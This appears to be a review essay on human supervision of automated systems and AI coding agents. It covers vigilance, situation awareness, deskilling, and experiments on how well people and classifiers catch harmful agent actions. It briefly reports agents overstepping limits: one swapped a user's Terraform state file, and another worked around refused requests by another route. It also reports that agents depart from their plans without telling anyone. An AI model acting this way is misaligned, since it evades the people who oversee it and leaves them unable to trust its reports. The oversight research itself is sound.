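A supervisor's interface might include an instruction to "confirm" an agent's work or to "find the error" in it. None of these experiments compared such wordings, so the evidence that wording affects judgement is indirect.

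The instruction "Find the error" implies that there is one, so it should loosen people's criterion, as false feedback about missed cancers did for Kunar and colleagues' volunteers. The wording could also improve sensitivity if it led people to compare the agent's claims with the evidence instead of skimming them. To distinguish these effects, researchers would need to test both instructions on the same mix of sound and faulty work and count false alarms as well as hits.

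General advice to be careful looks less promising. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive did not prevent the vigilance decrement. Jain and colleagues warned people in several places that the fact-checker's output could be misleading, and some groups over-relied on it anyway. The study had no comparison group that saw no warnings, so we can't tell whether over-reliance would have been worse without them.

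Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that industry guidelines and interface messages tell users to "audit", "review" or "double-check" AI output, but users get almost none of the tools they need to do so effectively. A supervisor who can't see which files an agent changed will struggle to find an error, however the instruction is worded.

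## What do supervisors stop understanding when the system does the work?

A supervisor can see everything on a display and still not realise that something is about to go wrong. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, into three levels: perception, understanding and anticipation.

A driver is on a motorway in a car that steers itself and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver is still responsible for watching the road. In 200 metres, the painted lane markings stop for roadworks. At the first level, the driver sees that the markings stop. At the second, they realise that the car steers by those markings and will soon have nothing to follow. At the third, they expect the car to drift towards the barrier, so they take hold of the wheel. At 110 km/h they have about six and a half seconds to do all this. A driver who doesn't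 know how the car steers may see the markings stop and still do nothing.

### Less looking, less thinking and hidden changes of mode

Automation can harm the first level by giving people less reason to look. Complacency and mind wandering both have this effect, though the evidence on drivers is mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that only some studies find a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation is on.

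Supervisors can understand a situation less well even if they keep watching it. A driver has to work out what each bend or brake light means to decide what to do, whereas a supervisor can see the same things without interpreting them. Psychologists have found that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read (the generation effect). Choosing an action may similarly help people remember the situation.

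Some evidence from brain recordings suggests that people process a machine's errors less thoroughly than a person's. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which an electrical response linked to information processing was weaker when people watched a machine make an error than when they watched a person do so. Either complacency or empathy with the other person could explain the difference.

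Anticipating what a machine will do is especially hard when it has several modes, which are settings that make it respond differently to the same input or situation. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. Endsley cites a possible example, an Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees means losing about 820 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as the crew intended.

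A machine can also change mode by itself. Suppose the car on the motorway switches off its steering when the markings disappear but keeps controlling its speed, and the only sign is a small icon turning grey. The driver can feel the car keeping its distance and may reasonably think it is still steering. Alexey Grigorev faced a similar problem after the agent swapped his state file, because `terraform destroy` looked the same as before but would now delete different things.

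### Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether people understand less when a machine makes their decisions. Their participants made route choices for a car with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. The experiment compared five levels of automation:

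1. The person chose without help.
2. The system made suggestions and the person chose.
3. The system chose, but needed the person's agreement to act.
4. The system chose and acted unless the person vetoed it.
5. The system chose and acted alone.

After the expert system failed, everyone had to decide without it, and people with low situation awareness took longer. Situation awareness was lowest under full automation and higher at intermediate levels of automation.

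People under full automation answered questions about the information itself about as well as others did, but they did worse on questions about what it meant. They had apparently looked at the information without thinking much about it. Endsley and Kiris therefore concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause, although complacency and poor vigilance can also reduce awareness. The experiment was probably too short for loss of skill to explain the result.

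The third level resembles approving each of an AI agent's actions, and the fourth resembles watching the agent with the power to stop it. The experiment suggests that either would keep a supervisor better informed than leaving the agent alone. But a supervisor who approves requests without reading them does little more active processing than one under full automation.

### The lumberjack effect

If the system's share of the work matters, increasing it should help while the system works and hurt when it fails. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. *Degree of automation* is their term for how much of a task the machine does. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. In a hospital, it might flag an abnormal reading, diagnose the patient, recommend a drug or run the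 pump that delivers it. The degree is higher if the machine also does the later stages, or does more of the work at any stage.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The studies rarely gave enough detail to compare effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each study and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed).

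| Outcome | Number of studies | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as rated by the person | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

With more automation, people generally performed better while it worked and worse once it failed. The results for workload and awareness were weaker. The workload trend narrowly missed statistical significance, and only five of the 11 studies of awareness found a loss. Two others found an increase, one of them Endsley's own paper with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

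The researchers counted two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant, so they may have counted real effects in small studies as ties. The tau values measure how consistently the rankings went in one direction, not how much worse people performed after a failure.

The researchers' most practical suggestion is that the harm is greatest when the machine goes from analysing information to choosing the action. In studies that crossed this boundary, the average tau for manual performance after a failure was −0.90. This seems to rest on only two studies, both from the same Berlin laboratory. One was the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, in which some students accepted a wrong diagnosis. Understanding could plausibly suffer at this boundary because people no longer have to decide anything, but two studies are not enough to establish that.

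A coding agent is well past this boundary because it chooses and carries out its own actions. If the finding applies to agents, a tool that explains a bug and leaves the developer to choose the repair should leave them better prepared to take over. It would also save them much less work, and saving work is what makes agents attractive.

### Returning to manual control

A more recent experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), tested the same boundary with many more people. In it, 204 students acted as air traffic controllers. They had to accept aircraft into their airspace, hand them on, and keep any two from coming too close.

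Half the students had a system that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. They had to judge which pairs were really in danger and move one aircraft in each of those pairs. The other half had a system that resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, the system missed the same six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve without help.

Students with the more automated system took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but the number they resolved did not differ reliably. They reported more trust in the system, but their workload was not reliably lower.

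The delay fits the lumberjack effect but doesn't show that these students understood less, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. The students with the less automated system were already comparing pairs of aircraft, so they may have been looking at the right part of the screen more often. They also raised more false alarms, which suggests that they may have been readier to intervene. The 12-second figure also leaves out conflicts that people never noticed, because response times exist only for conflicts that they resolved.

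The experiment also suggests that overwork can leave supervisors poorly prepared to take over, even when automation has reduced their part in the task. This complicates the idea that people recover badly because automation leaves them with too little to do. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue and trust from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve the next missed conflict were 1.75 times lower. Rising fatigue had a similar, smaller effect. Rising trust went with better detection, whereas an earlier study by the same team had linked it to slower responses.

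### Does the trade-off occur in real control rooms?

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students doing simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the effect with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with a computerised system at three degrees of automation.

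Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled a failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Several of the scientists behind the meta-analysis disagreed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important was that the simulation didn't test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the system helping people stops working or gives wrong instructions. In the simulation, a valve in the plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working, and a system that helps people manage faults should help them deal with a stuck valve.

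They also objected to the measure of awareness, which required the operators to say which plant readings were important. The operators might have known this from their training without knowing what the readings were at the time, such as whether a valve was open.

The operators' own impressions fitted the lumberjack effect better. They reported more difficulty staying involved in the task as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), which presents four simulator studies, gives some statistical support to this objection. The rise in measured awareness was borderline (p = 0.05), while the evidence that the operators' impressions changed was stronger (p < 0.01). Still, people can feel less involved without performing worse.

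The last two objections were that each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal an effect on performance, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance. Without that measure, the researchers could examine only one side of the trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall?*, kept to their sceptical conclusion. They suspected that the effect is too small to matter outside the laboratory, in which case finding no effect is informative. Skraaning and Jamieson later examined several airline accidents and argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, because automation can work as its designers intended and still cause trouble when a faulty sensor gives it wrong data. Their argument is a good reason to study failures in the surrounding system, but it doesn't answer the objection that a correctly working procedure aid is a poor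 test of what happens when the aid fails.

The other simulator studies raise a different problem for the lumberjack effect. In a 2009 study, automation brought a plant from a cold start to half power, and experts searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of events. They found 17 probable cases, but on closer examination they did not find the expected loss of performance. In a 1998 study, experts had labelled six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the labels from records of what the automatic devices had done, they could get almost any classification by changing the formula. The degree of automation is hard to use as a predictor if nobody can say which of two real jobs is more automated.

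Other work in complex settings doesn't settle the dispute. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures for a nuclear plant led to good performance and lower mental workload but reduced the operator's awareness, much as the lumberjack effect predicts. Balfe reports in *Impact of Automation* that perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both disruption and normal operation. But a disruption isn't necessarily an automation failure, so this result doesn't show how people would cope if they had to take over.

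The trade-off is therefore fairly well supported for people doing simple tasks and uncertain for trained crews. Perhaps crews who know a plant well can rebuild their understanding quickly when they need it. If so, developers supervising an agent in code they don't know may be more vulnerable than nuclear operators, although none of these experiments tested developers.

### Loss of skill

The problem discussed so far is that supervisors don't know what is happening now. Bainbridge also worried that they would forget how to do the work. A clear display of the current situation can help only with the first problem.

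*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence on doctors. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when doctors were using it for some patients but not others.

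Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is about 1.5 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the effect could be small or large. All 19 doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying than it would be for trainees.

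The study cannot show that using AI caused the decline. The researchers compared different patients at different times, and had no comparison group of clinics that continued without AI over the same months. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the clinics may have become busier. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. All the examinations were done by 19 doctors, so a change in the habits of a few could have had a large effect on the result.

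Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word even if the AI was responsible. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for a marker on the screen, and searched less actively when there wasn't one. That might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the doctors to judge images in which the suspicious area is already outlined. The doctors would do worse than before if they had lost the ability to recognise adenomas, but not if they had only begun to search less.

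### Does situation awareness explain anything?

Some researchers think the concept of situation awareness merely renames the failures it is meant to explain. In 1995 the psychologist John Flach warned that it could lead to a circular argument, in which a pilot responded badly because he had lost situation awareness, and we know he had lost it because he responded badly. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a similar complaint in 2004 about several popular terms in the field, including complacency. They argued that these terms substitute one label for another without describing how the error happens.

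The criticism applies to part of the meta-analysis. Some of its studies measured awareness by asking people about the situation or having them rate their own awareness, but the meta-analysis also counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness. If we call following wrong advice a loss of awareness, we can't then use that loss to explain why someone followed the advice.

Defenders of situation awareness, including Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in a 2008 article, reply that it is distinct from performance and can be measured separately. A researcher can pause the task before anything goes wrong, ask the person what is happening, and then see whether the answers predict how well they cope. Endsley and Kiris's experiment supports this defence, because people who knew less about the situation recovered more slowly. The link doesn't prove that poor awareness caused the delay,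 since a tired or uninterested person might do badly on both. Still, the experiment tested a prediction that could have failed, and the circular argument makes no such prediction.

The nuclear experiment also shows that measured awareness and performance are different things, since one rose while the other did not detectably change. But this finding depends heavily on the measure of awareness. Wickens and colleagues had good reasons to doubt that ranking the importance of plant readings captures an operator's awareness. But if researchers decide which measure counts only after seeing the results, no experiment can count against the theory.

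The three levels are most useful when they lead to specific questions. Before the motorway driver reaches the roadworks, a researcher could ask the driver whether the lane markings continue, what the car uses to steer, and where the car will be in ten seconds. A driver who gets only the second question wrong needs to learn how the car works. A warning to watch the road would do little to help.

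## How well do people review the actions of AI agents?

A few researchers have planted harmful actions among an agent's requests and counted how many people stopped. In the largest of these experiments, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. People did much better in two smaller experiments but still approved a large share of the harmful actions.

### Anthropic's approval experiment

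In the experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 professional testers worked in an environment built for the experiment. They knew it only as a coding study, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) checks the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how far the two overlapped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

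| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

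The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

### Is the human rate really that low?

With over a thousand testers, chance can't explain the 13.6%. The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. This would matter little if the researchers had chosen at random when the command appeared and every tester had got far enough to see it, but Anthropic doesn't say how they chose. Suppose half the testers are careful and block 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and block 5%. Together they block 17%. If only the hasty testers get through 50 prompts before the session ends, the late figure will be 5% even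 though nobody has become less careful.

If the decline is real, it is usually called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, describes this as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The name suggests tiredness, but 50 safe prompts may also have led the testers to expect another safe one. Giving testers a break would be one way to distinguish these explanations, because it should help a tired tester but not change what the tester expects.

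The testers also had an incentive to approve everything, because a refusal might have delayed their work and a missed problem would not have harmed them. A developer whose own database is at risk should be more careful. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual, so the experiment could either understate or overstate how well people review agents' actions.

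Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown. It would be about 0.8 if they refused 3% of safe commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse requests in general, and zero if they refused 13.6%.

Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours. It published the experiment in the announcement that auto mode would become a default, not in a research paper, and nobody seems to have replicated it independently. The company's interest is a good reason to replicate it, but the gap is very wide. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 41%.

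A better reason for caution is that the testers may not represent careful reviewers. In its engineering post, Anthropic reports testing auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Some of the cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do stop harmful actions in their own work. Anthropic says in the post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

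Anthropic's data from real use don't settle how much this matters. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode. If they kept manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if people reviewed actions as well as auto mode's classifier did.

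### Two smaller experiments

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how often people refuse safe actions as well as harmful ones. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke a rule that the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action refused 45% of the harmful requests and 8.3% of the safe ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent (d′ of about 1.26), but they leaned towards approving.

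Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third wrote general rules in advance. The differences Yan reports imply that the people who reviewed each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach and the automated reviewer roughly 54%. That gap could be due to chance, but the study shows no sign of the very large lead that the classifier had in Anthropic's experiment.

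| Experiment | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests that people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | about 60% |

People blocked far more where harmful requests were common, as the prevalence effect predicts. The three studies also differed in who took part, what the prompts showed and how obvious the harm was, so prevalence may explain only some of the gap. But real use of agents is presumably much more like the study in the first row, where harm is rare.

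Yan's experiment also suggests that the number of prompts alone doesn't explain why people approve harmful actions. The group with rules could tell the agent to always allow a kind of action, never allow it, or ask each time. They mostly chose "ask", and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Yet they let more overreach through than the group that approved everything. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at the prompt. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger.

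### Why do users approve 97% of commands but reject 39% of plans?

The approval rate for permission prompts depends mainly on how often the agent asks for something unwanted. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex, but a rate that high could also occur with careful reviewers. Anthropic's engineering post had put the rate at 93%, and the increase could mean that users had become more careless or that the agent had become better.

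The 97% includes reluctant approvals. Salerno and colleagues point out that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. Refusing a request doesn't always work. After one of their interviewees turned down several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

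The same users are less compliant about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposes, so they evidently don't approve everything it shows them. One likely reason is that a plan gives them something to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), reviewers get the most information from plans and displays of changed lines, and the least from the single-line commands that make up most approval prompts. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files that the study examined, and automatic approval played a part in 80.

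People may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a simpler design. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The 39% figure is therefore good evidence that users read plans, but it is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

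### Developers' shortcuts

Reading the plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the experienced developers they interviewed often assumed it would. After the agent finished, several judged its work by the plan instead of what it had done. One said he didn't care what happened in between. Judging the work by the plan is much quicker than reading the code, but it fails whenever the agent departs from the plan without reporting it.

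The interviewed developers used three other shortcuts when reviewing finished work: they treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

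Each of these can be sensible. A good set of tests may find more errors than a tired reader would, but the agent may have written the tests too, and a silent defect will pass them. Skimming can reveal an unnecessary file, but probably not a plausible-looking mistake, which 51% of Wu and colleagues' respondents found hard to spot. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is the riskiest of the four because the developer checks least where they are least able to notice a mistake. Some developers gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, but this helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

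Almost none of these developers watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, not watching could be dangerous on a task that runs for hours. In their view, developers take shortcuts and settle for a good-enough review because agents produce too much, too fast, for anyone to examine it all, not because developers are lazy. The interviews show why developers take shortcuts, but not how many errors get through as a result.

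### The effort of checking

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a second group of 20 volunteers saw the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done, as well as the exact action. They refused 67.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 45% in the first group, and 12.5% of the safe ones, compared with 8.3%. Their d′ was about 1.6 instead of 1.26, so the extra information seems to have improved their judgement as well as making them more willing to refuse. But they typically took 38.6 seconds per decision instead of 16.3, and they rated the work as considerably more demanding.

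In their 2026 paper *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues tried to measure this kind of burden, which they called *verification load*, in people who program with AI. According to a review of the paper on the CHI 2026 map, a website about a conference on human-computer interaction, 60 people did three Python programming tasks. They worked without AI or with one of three interfaces to the same model: suggestions as they typed, a chat window, or a structured form for prompts. The researchers calculated verification load from traces of each person's work, such as failed runs, long pauses, rewritten code and switches between windows.

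People finished faster with AI, produced more correct code and reported a lower workload. But stress and fatigue grew from task to task, and verification load statistically accounted for part of the increase. This fits the idea that AI replaces the work of writing code with the work of checking it, but doesn't prove it, because failed runs and long pauses are also signs of struggling, which is tiring whether or not there is anything to check. Participants also used an assistant for short exercises in a single session, rather than supervising a long-running agent.

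Wu and colleagues' survey of developers found similar evidence for agents. Nearly three in five developers found it very or extremely demanding to review code they had not written, and about as many said the same of keeping track of changes across files and sessions. 69% agreed that people could not keep up with agents' code by reading it line by line.

### Are experienced users careless or selective?

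Developers might cope with this burden by checking only what matters. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that experienced users do this. In the company's records from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

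The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Someone who approves every step can correct the agent at an approval prompt, so part of the rise may be corrections that users would otherwise have made there. Turns may also be longer when nobody has to approve anything. If they were twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than interrupting 5% of the shorter turns. The Decoder interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

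By Claude's classification, the most common reason for interrupting the agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. A correction can prevent harm, but most of these interruptions look like attempts to steer the agent.

The most experienced users may have supervised differently from the start, because they were unusually heavy users. The data on experience cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published its findings in February must have averaged about five a day.

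If these users check less where little can go wrong, they are being selective and using their time well. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did this. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code for a larger system. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API are irreversible, so most mistakes there should be possible to undo.

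Wu and colleagues found much less evidence of selectivity. How much freedom developers gave an agent depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work, which explained only about 2% of the variation. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not compensate with more safeguards. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also tended to approve more actions without close review. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

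Selective supervision should produce the opposite pattern, though the survey may exaggerate the one it found. Some people choose high answers to almost any question, and they would report more freedom, more awareness of problems and more careless approvals together. Heavy users might also hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the association with awareness remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

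Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than people can follow and keep asking them to approve it, so people stop paying close attention. Like Bainbridge, they also expect people to lose skills they no longer practise. They add that the decline could reinforce itself. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce more of it, making careful review even harder.

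They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. This is a fair distinction, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. There is some evidence that some people become less careful with time and others more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers over time. One participant recalled having been much more cautious six months earlier, while another was spending more time checking whether the code was correct and secure.

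The early steps of Mitchell and colleagues' argument have more support than the later ones. Anthropic's testers may have missed more in longer sessions, but that would not show a lasting loss of ability. The drop in detection among Polish endoscopists after their clinics introduced AI may be closer to a lasting loss, but it has other possible explanations. Nobody has yet tested the predicted training loop.

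Selective and degraded supervisors can look identical in usage records, since both approve more and read less, but they should differ in what they catch. Compared with a beginner, a selective supervisor should miss more harmless mistakes but stop at least as many dangerous commands, while a degraded one should miss more of both. Researchers could test this by planting harmless mistakes and dangerous commands in the ordinary sessions of new and experienced users, with the users' consent and without letting anything harmful run. Anthropic's experiment comes close, but its testers were working on someone else's code, and the company doesn't report how experienced they were with agents.

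## Do supervisors know how well they are monitoring?

Supervisors who don't know they are monitoring badly have no reason to slow down, ask a colleague to look, or refuse to approve the work. Most of the experiments described so far recorded what people caught but not how well they thought they had checked. In October 2026, researchers in Singapore and at MIT published an experiment that recorded both, and people's confidence was a very poor guide to what they had caught.

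### Confidence in defective code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to build six small features with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one feature, code with a visible failure for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. Participants could hand in a solution only when it passed a set of automatic checks. These checks caught the visible failures, which a comment explained, but missed the silent defects. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

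In one task, the code had to add up what each club member owed. The silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would appear to owe $50. In another task, the code had to merge overlapping class times, but it also merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

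Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable record. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 solutions that still contained a silent defect.

Confidence was slightly lower when the defect remained, but not by enough to be useful. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones. Only one of 12 people fixed the class times, and average confidence on that task was 4.08. Confidence was lowest, at 3.83, on a task where half the participants found the defect.

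Participants may still not have been too confident overall. They handed in 214 solutions, 43 of them faulty, so if the rest were correct, about 80% of their work was right. Someone who was 80% sure of every solution would have been well calibrated but unable to tell which solutions to recheck. Participants didn't rate their confidence in percentages, so we can't say how close they were to this. But supervisors need to be less confident in faulty work to know what to recheck, and participants were barely less confident when their solutions were faulty.

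Less skilled programmers resolved fewer of the silent defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Participants who called themselves beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with using agents had no detectable relationship with finding defects.

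The 39% is specific to these six defects, whose resolution rates ranged from 8% to 75%. The tasks were also short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant gave this as the reason for putting in less effort. Low stakes could explain a lack of checking, but not why people who had checked so little were so sure of the result.

### Where checking failed

Few participants simply accepted what the agent gave them. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond running the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task, which shows where the 43 unsuccessful attempts ended:

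| How far the participant got | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but an unrelated one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

General checking accounts for more than half of the failures. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the defect, even though the requirements covered cancellations. The person had to test a refund or notice the mistake in the code. Some participants also relied on the agent to decide what to check. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write the tests.

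In five tasks, participants had the evidence but didn't recognise it. For example, the engineering students opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. A record of the participants' actions would show that they had run the right test.

People who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who didn't spent 5.8. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time is probably a result of finding the defect, since they then had to fix it and test the repair, so the difference doesn't show that spending longer leads people to find more defects. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate the two groups.

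### Feedback and recent failures

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. In the second round, participants resolved 18 of 35 silent defects (51.4%), up from 10 of 36 (27.8%). They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, compared with 31% in the first round. One participant said that failing a task that had seemed to go well made them suspect a trap, so they checked more carefully.

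We can't credit the feedback with the whole improvement, because no group did both rounds without it. Practice may have helped, and people who have seen one hidden defect will naturally expect another.

Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. Participants' performance moved closer to their confidence in the second round, so in one sense they were better calibrated. But nearly half of the defects remained, and participants who left one in place still rated their confidence in their solution at 3.94 on average.

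A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 defects involved only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. They also report that participants resolved 40% of all 35 defects, which is 14, but the two counts add up to 13. If the extra success was among the 11, the difference would not be statistically significant.

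If the effect is real, an occasional obvious mistake is unlikely to keep supervisors alert for long. When an agent usually works well, supervisors would see plenty of correct results after each mistake and could relax again.

### When a thoroughness rating is informative

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative than their confidence. The ratings averaged 4.14 when participants resolved a silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people resolved one of their two silent defects but not the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the defect they resolved, and only one of them rated it less thorough.

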